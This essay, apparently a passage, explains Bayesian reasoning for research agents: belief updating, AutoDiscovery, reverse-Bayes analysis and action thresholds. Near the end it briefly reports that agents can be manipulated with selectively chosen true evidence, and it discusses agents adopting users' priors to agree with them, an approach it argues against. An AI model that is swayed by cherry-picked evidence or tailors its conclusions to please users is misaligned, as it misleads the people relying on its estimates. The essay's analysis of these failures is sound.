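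Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight near 64, although Opus has a reasoning step that users can't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the record's weight, so the problem isn't confined to small models. The task is artificial, however, because coin tosses are independent and equally informative, unlike medical trials.

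Stating a prior in a prompt has a similar problem. When Li and colleagues told models to assume a certain probability of heads, no model revised it after 16 tosses when asked about the next 100. Four of the six models they examined most closely did revise it when asked about the next toss. A model told to "assume that this therapy is very unlikely to work" may therefore revise that assumption in light of new evidence, or may keep it whatever the evidence shows.

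### A forecaster that writes down its belief

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a written record of its belief while it searches the web. After each search, the model records a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. The agent can take up to ten steps per question, and the final forecast is the average of five separate attempts.

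Murphy tested the agent on 400 past forecasting questions, with filters to keep out information from after the forecast date. Forecasts were scored on the Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. Adding the written belief raised the agent's score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but did not improve it with GPT-5.4. The questions were realistic and the models full-sized, but forecasts about past events are an imperfect substitute for live ones because some later information can slip through.

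The written belief also lets a reader see where a forecast came from. One question asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one attempt, the agent started with an estimate of 50% and lowered it to 5% after deciding that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the estimate to 65% when it read that President Trump had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. It finally lowered the estimate to 28% because the site used static images that somebody would have to redraw. The site did not make the change in time.

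A jump from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 35. The order and Google's change don't justify a ratio that high, since both could easily have happened without WorldAtlas following. The 5% was more likely a poor prior, which the agent set before it knew the president had ordered the change. A reader can spot this problem only because the agent wrote down each number.

The model updated the agent's probabilities by judgement rather than calculation. Murphy also tried calculating the updates with Bayes' theorem on 80 of the questions. For each set of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event was going to happen, and how typical they would be if it wasn't. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and used the ratio of the two as the likelihood ratio, so ratings of 8 and 2 would give 8.5 / 2.5, or 3.4. The best version of this method scored 65.7,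 compared with 70.4 for the model's direct judgement and 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone.

It got that far only after Murphy shrank every ratio, so that 3.4 counted as about 1.5. One likely reason this was needed is that search results repeat each other, so multiplying their ratios counts the same information several times. The formula is correct, but a model's rating of how typical a page looks is a poor estimate of a likelihood. Pham and Tran's classifier learned from cases with known answers, which may be why calculation worked better for them on GRACE, but the classifier lost its accuracy on unfamiliar documents.

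### AutoDiscovery's evidence weight

AutoDiscovery combines a language model's prior with new results by a fixed formula. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it to explore a dataset without being given a question (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, *AutoDiscovery*, 2025). The model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it on the data. The system prompts the model 30 times before the test and 30 times after it to judge whether the hypothesis is true. If *k* of the first answers and *m* of the second are "true", the model's measured belief in the hypothesis changes from (1 + *k*) / 32 to (1 + *k* + *m*) / 62.

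An update from February 2026 added an evidence weight, *w*, which multiplies the second set of answers:

**belief after the test = (1 + k + wm) / (2 + 30 + 30w)**

Agarwal and colleagues give an example of why they don't simply ask the model for its updated belief. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. The formula gave 0.74. Doubling the evidence weight would lower this to about 0.66, and halving it would raise it to about 0.82.

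The formula is better than ignoring the prior, but it averages the two sets of answers as if they were tosses of the same coin. If the 25 facts on each side were equally strong, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1, and Bayes' theorem would leave the belief at 0.96.

Averaging also handles implausible claims badly. If the model never answers "true" before the test, the starting belief is 1/32, or about 3%, whether it should be 1% or one in a million. If the model then answers "true" all 30 times, the belief rises to exactly 50%. A study of 50 patients and a study of 50,000 give the same result if the model's answers are the same. An evidence weight of 3 would raise the belief to 75%. The weight sets how easily the system's belief changes, but someone still has to judge how strong the evidence is.

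### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery uses the change in belief to decide what to test next. Its search method returns to lines of inquiry that have produced surprises while still trying new ones. In the original version, a result counted as a surprise only if it moved the belief across 50%. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

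Selecting for surprise also selects for claims with low priors. A positive result could count as a surprise only if the model had rated the hypothesis at most 50% likely. A significant result that raises a claim's probability from 50% to 94% would raise that of a claim starting at 5% to only 46%. A list of the most surprising positive results will therefore contain a larger share of false ones than a list of all positive results.

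Surprises in the other direction, where the model rated a hypothesis as likely but the data didn't support it, were more common. These can mislead too. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true and a study with 80% power then finds nothing significant, the claim still has about a 65% chance of being true.

Some results seem surprising only because the model has not updated its beliefs after earlier ones. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that, in one comparison, 25% of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery counted as surprising followed from its own earlier discoveries. Updating the model's beliefs as results came in removed this source of false surprise and steered the search towards other hypotheses.

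### How researchers checked the discoveries

Agarwal and colleagues had two people inspect 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments on one dataset. About 98% were valid tests of their hypotheses, and about 98% had code that followed the plan. This shows that the system did the analyses it described, but not that the patterns would appear in new data. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the system can produce spurious findings without human oversight.

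In a separate study, people with advanced degrees in science or engineering were surprised by 67% of the claims that counted as surprises for the model. This supports using surprise to find unexpected claims, but a false claim can be just as surprising as a true one.

Testing hypotheses on data the system has not seen is a better check. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) did this with another agent, DiscoPER, and 72.7% of its hypotheses passed. The paper notes that an agent can raise this figure by proposing obvious hypotheses, so it also reports that DiscoPER rediscovered 8 of 9 published patterns. AutoDiscovery has an incentive to avoid obvious hypotheses, so its pass rate on such a test would probably be lower.

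An agent can also limit what it claims. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a written record of each hypothesis, the rival explanations, the evidence and the remaining gaps. In one example, dyslexic readers lost more accuracy than others when they read faster. The result was significant, but a robustness check was inconclusive, so the system kept the claim cautious. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the system's set of claims to the closest competitor's on 31 of 40 datasets. It assessed whether the analyses supported the claims, but did not test them on new data.

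AutoDiscovery's best-checked result concerns invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had thought provoked little immune response. The system found more immune activity than expected in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a widely studied collection of tumour data. Ai2 (2026) reports that researchers then found the same pattern in a separate group of patients and saw immune cells around the tumours in tissue samples. The tissue samples are especially valuable because an error in the original dataset or the agent's code could not explain the cells seen in them. According to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, the researchers cautioned that the finding doesn't prove that immunotherapy would work.

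The system's first run produced nothing new of clinical value. The finding came from a second run, which an oncologist had started with a short text. The pattern was not entirely new either. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response*, published in 2018, had used the same atlas to compare one subtype of lobular cancer with the more common ductal kind. It found higher activity of almost all types of immune cell in the lobular tumours and used a second patient dataset for validation. An agent that had searched the literature first would have given the pattern a higher prior.

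One confirmed finding is weak evidence about the rest. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that researchers had used the system to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May 2026. It mentions several social-science findings that appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. Estimating how often AutoDiscovery's surprises are true would require checking a random sample of them, including the ones nobody found exciting.

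## What should an agent report and do when a claim stays improbable?

Suppose an agent reads a sound trial that raises the probability that a remedy works from 1% to 14%. The agent now knows how strongly to believe the claim, but it still has to decide what to tell the user, whether to recommend the remedy and whether to look for more evidence. It could reasonably tell the user that the remedy probably doesn't work, recommend it anyway because it is cheap and harmless, and spend a few cents checking whether the researchers registered the trial in advance.

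An answer such as "there is no good evidence for this" does not separate these decisions. One user will take it as a criticism of the trial, another as a judgement on the remedy, and a third as advice not to try it.

### Giving the verdict and its two parts

An agent could reach the verdict "this probably doesn't work" after reading a careless trial of a promising drug or an excellent trial of a homeopathic pill. If the agent reports only the verdict, a user who knows something it doesn't, such as an unpublished laboratory result, can't tell which part of the reasoning to correct. A bare verdict is short, though, and many users want nothing else.

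The agent could instead report that the trial multiplies the odds that the remedy works by about 16, that roughly one in a hundred remedies of this kind works, and that together these give a 14% chance that this one does. Pham and Tran's two-part answers similarly separate what the documents imply from information already in the model.

Reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior matters even more when one agent passes results to another. Suppose two agents start with a prior of 1%, read different trials with a likelihood ratio of 16 each, and both report 14%. A third agent that averages their answers also gets 14%. If they had reported the ratios, the third agent could have multiplied them to get 256, which raises the 1% prior to 72%, provided the trials share no flaw.

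If an agent reports the prior odds and the strength of the new evidence separately, people can quote one without the other. A seller of sugar pills could advertise that a trial multiplied the odds that they work by 16, without mentioning how low the odds were before the trial. An agent should therefore state its verdict first and put both parts directly after it.

### Reverse-Bayes analysis

Sometimes an agent has no prior it can defend, or knows that its readers will never agree on one. Reverse-Bayes analysis starts from a conclusion and works out what prior a reader would need to reach it:

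**prior odds needed = posterior odds wanted / likelihood ratio**

In *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. Good imagined a person guessing random digits from 0 to 9. Each correct guess is ten times as likely with perfect extrasensory perception as without it, so 20 in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰. Anyone with prior odds above 1 in 10²⁰ should then think the power is more likely real than not. Three correct guesses would persuade only people whose prior odds were above 1 in 1,000.

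Good used imaginary results to help people discover their own priors. A reader who would still be unconvinced after 20 correct guesses either has a prior below 10⁻²⁰ or, more sensibly, suspects a trick.

For a trial with a p-value of 0.01, the observed effect is 2.576 standard errors from zero. Goodman's upper limit on the likelihood ratio is then e^(2.576²/2), or about 28. A reader who wants even odds needs prior odds of at least 1 to 28, a probability of 3.5%. A reader who wants to be 95% sure needs posterior odds of 19 to 1, so the prior odds must be at least 19 to 28, a probability of about 41%.

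The limit that Sellke and colleagues derived is stricter and requires higher priors.

| p-value | Likelihood ratio at most (Goodman / Sellke) | Prior needed for even odds | Prior needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.8 / 2.5 | 13% / 29% | 74% / 89% |
| 0.01 | 28 / 8 | 3.5% / 11% | 41% / 70% |
| 0.001 | 224 / 53 | 0.4% / 1.8% | 8% / 26% |

The reader needs a higher prior than these if the trial may be flawed. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would have produced the positive result even if the claim were false, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however small the p-value. The reader then needs a prior of at least 9% to reach even odds that the claim is true, and at least 66% to reach a 95% probability.

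Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people pick whatever prior gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that the reader still has to compare the required prior with outside evidence. They are right, but an agent has to make that comparison explicit, because a required prior of 3.5% sounds modest. For a 30C homeopathic remedy, it is 35,000 times the sceptic's prior of one in a million.

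Matthews has also developed a version for the size of an effect, called the Analysis of Credibility. It calculates how sceptical a reader would have to be to find a significant result unconvincing. Held and colleagues apply it to the RECOVERY trial, in which corticosteroids cut the odds of death among hospital patients with COVID-19 by about 41%. To remain unconvinced, a sceptic would need good reason to think that the drugs were unlikely to cut those odds by more than 16%. That scepticism is equivalent to having already seen a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group and no difference in deaths. Few people could point to such evidence, so the result is hard to dismiss.

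Like the standard sceptical prior, this calculation suits claims about corticosteroids better than claims about homeopathy. When a claim is probably false outright, the agent should use the odds version.

Findings with no relevant earlier evidence need another approach. Matthews calls such a finding "intrinsically credible" if the observed effect falls outside the range allowed by a sceptical prior just strong enough to cancel it. This requires a p-value of 0.013 or less. Held's stricter version also accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate and requires a p-value of about 0.0056 or less.

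The test is reasonable for unfamiliar claims, but it doesn't account for any knowledge that contradicts the claim. Frass's lung-cancer trial of homeopathy, with a p-value of about 0.01, would pass Matthews's version of the test but fail Held's. Neither version could have detected the reported data manipulation.

### How probable a claim must be before acting on it

Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the claim is true, *H* the harm of acting if it is false, and *p* the probability that it is true. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. The first is larger when:

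**p > H / (B + H)**

The threshold is 50% only when the benefit and the harm are equal. Suppose a measure costs $5, has no side effects and, if it works, prevents an illness the patient would pay $5,000 to avoid. *B* is $4,995 and *H* is $5, so the threshold is 0.1%. A measure with a 14% chance of working is well above the threshold. The same reasoning applied to handwashing in Vienna.

A harmless measure can still not be worth its price. A 30C homeopathic remedy that had a one-in-a-million chance of working before any trial has about a 1 in 62,500 chance after one positive trial. If a working remedy would be worth $5,000, the expected benefit is 8 cents, which doesn't justify spending $5.

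The threshold is much higher when a remedy replaces something that works. Suppose the usual treatment cures 90 patients in 100, and the new remedy would cure 95 if it works and 10 if it doesn't, because some patients recover anyway. Switching would gain 5 cures if the remedy works and lose 80 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 80/85, or 94%. If a positive trial raises the probability that the remedy works from 10% to 64%, the remedy is probably the better treatment, but switching would still lower the expected number of cures from 90 to about 64.

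A sugar pill that may be acceptable alongside ordinary care can therefore be dangerous if it replaces that care. An agent asked whether a remedy is "worth a try" needs to find out what the patient would give up to try it.

People can also exploit the formula by exaggerating. A seller who promises ten times the benefit cuts a low threshold to about a tenth of its value. An agent should therefore give a claim of a huge benefit a lower prior than a claim of some benefit, because large benefits were rare in the Cochrane trials.

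### When another test is worth its cost

More evidence has practical value only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a health service could adopt a treatment that would bring $100 million in benefits if it works and waste $20 million if it doesn't. Adoption is worthwhile if the probability that the treatment works is above 20/120, or about 17%. A trial with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold would cost $2 million.

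If the service would otherwise reject the treatment, the trial helps by producing a true positive, which happens with probability 0.8*p*. It does damage by producing a false positive, with probability 0.05(1 − *p*). In millions of dollars:

**value of the trial = 0.8p × 100 − 0.05(1 − p) × 20 = 81p − 1**

If this is negative, a positive result would leave the probability below 17%. The service would then ignore the result, so the trial would be worth nothing.

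| Prior | After a positive result | After a null result | Would a result change the decision? | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.00002% | No | −$2.0 million |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | No | −$2.0 million |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% | Yes | −$1.4 million |
| 10% | 64% | 2% | Yes | +$5.1 million |
| 50% | 94% | 17.4% | No | −$2.0 million |

The trial becomes worth running at a prior of about 3.7%. It is not worth running at the 50% prior in the last row, even though uncertainty is greatest there. The service would adopt the treatment without a trial, and would still adopt it after a null result, which would leave the probability just above the 16.7% threshold. An agent that always investigates whatever it is least sure about will therefore waste some of its effort.

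A cheaper test can make a claim with a low prior worth investigating. Suppose the prior is 1%, and researchers first run a laboratory experiment with the same power and false-positive rate as the trial, paying for the trial only if the experiment succeeds. The experiment would succeed about 6% of the time, and success would raise the claim's probability to 14%, where the trial is worth $8.3 million more than it costs. The experiment is therefore worth running if it costs less than about $475,000. This supports Ernst's proposal to demand laboratory effects before testing improbable treatments in people.

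If a claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even a perfect test would be worth only one millionth of $100 million, or $100. This calculation doesn't weaken Gorski and Novella's case against trials of homeopathy.

Research agents mostly look things up, and a search or a rerun of somebody's code can cost less than a dollar. Such checks are worth making even for claims that would never justify a trial, such as Sakana's speed-ups. But a fifth article repeating the same press release adds no evidence.

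### Evidence chosen by someone with a purpose

Suppose a company gives an agent the results of three positive trials of its remedy. If the company ran only those three and each has a likelihood ratio of 16, together they multiply the odds by 4,096 and raise a 1% prior to about 98%.

If it ran 40 trials and sent the best three, those three are much weaker evidence. At least three of the 40 would almost certainly be positive if the remedy works, but there is also about a 32% chance of that if it does nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3, which raises a 1% probability to only 3%. With 100 trials to choose from, the ratio is about 1.1, so the three papers should barely change the agent's estimate.

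Each paper may be honestly reported, so checking them one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The likelihood ratio has to compare the probability that the agent would *receive* this evidence if the claim were true with the probability that it would receive it if the claim were false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that most of the language models they tested usually accepted unsupported claims when the case for them was assembled from true fragments.

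Selection weakens evidence but doesn't normally turn it into evidence against the claim, because companies with good products also send their best results. The exception is when the agent would expect more positive results if the claim were true. If the company sent every positive trial it had, and the agent learns that it ran 40 trials, then three positives count against the remedy, because a working remedy would have produced about 32.

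An agent can ask the supplier for a list of all the trials, compare it with a registry and run its own search, using search terms it fixed before reading the supplied papers. If it can't find out how many trials there were, it should report a range. Here the ratio could be from about 1 to 4,096, and readers couldn't tell from a single number that the answer depends almost entirely on what the company left out.

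### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October version is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

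The October 2025 version, since replaced, gave detailed instructions on uncertainty and contested claims. It told models answering factual questions to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support" and to communicate uncertainty when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" (OpenAI, 2025). The second instruction fits the idea of an action threshold, since the difference between 14% and 20% matters to a user only if it could change what the user does.

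But the same version told models to "avoid quantifying" their uncertainty unless a user or developer asked for numbers. That makes sense in casual conversation, where a precise percentage can suggest more knowledge than the model has. It is a poor default for a research agent, because "unlikely" covers both 14% and one in a million, which can justify opposite decisions.

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, with a confident right answer at the top, no answer in the middle, and a confident wrong answer at the bottom. How sure a model must be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a ranking doesn't specify. In Pham and Tran's scoring, equal rewards and penalties set the threshold at 50%.

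Deferring to the view with the strongest scientific support works well for homeopathy, but it would have worked less well for ulcers in 1986, when most doctors still blamed acid and the evidence for bacteria was growing. An agent could have reported the majority view accurately and still given the bacterial theory a rising probability. The instruction left open how far a model should depart from the experts when it thinks new evidence has made their view outdated.

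Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude", but adds that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists "calibrated" among the qualities the constitution counts as part of honesty.

Calibration is a good goal, but it doesn't determine the prior for a particular claim. A model that gave every new treatment a 50% chance of beating the old one would be well calibrated on Djulbegovic's sample of Cochrane trials but far too optimistic about a 30C homeopathic remedy. It also matters which claims the model has to distinguish, and a general instruction to be calibrated doesn't specify them.

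### Should the agent use the user's prior?

A user who believes in homeopathy might ask an agent to start from a 50% chance that a remedy works. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 would raise that chance to 94%.

The agent has good reasons to listen to the user. The user may know things the agent doesn't, especially if they are, say, a chemist who has worked with a compound for ten years. The agent's prior may also be poor, as some were in Zou and Liu's tests. And if millions of people rely on the same model, they will share its mistakes about what is plausible and may not run the experiments that would correct them.

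An agent can respect a person's choice to take a pill without agreeing with them about whether it contains anything. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the October 2026 text as warning against a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", but that passage concerns what people want and choose.

The main argument against deference is that the user's belief doesn't make the remedy any more likely to work. The 50% may come from an advertisement, or from the trial the agent is assessing, in which case the agent would count the trial twice. Other people can also bear the consequences, as when a parent chooses a treatment for a child. And an agent that adopts each user's prior will use the same trial to tell a believer that the remedy almost certainly works and a sceptic that it almost certainly doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out something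 close to this by telling models not to change their stance "solely to agree with the user".

An agent can do the user's calculation without endorsing it. It can explain that someone who starts at 50% should end at 94%, that chemistry supports a far lower starting point, and that its own estimate is therefore tiny. If the user offers a reason for the 50%, the agent should treat that reason as evidence and count it only once.

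Users have a much stronger claim to decide how much the benefits and harms matter. A patient with no remaining treatments may see little to lose from a remedy with a 2% chance of working, while another patient may want to spend the time and money on something else. The agent can lower or raise the threshold for action to suit either judgement, but it should tell both patients that the chance is 2%.
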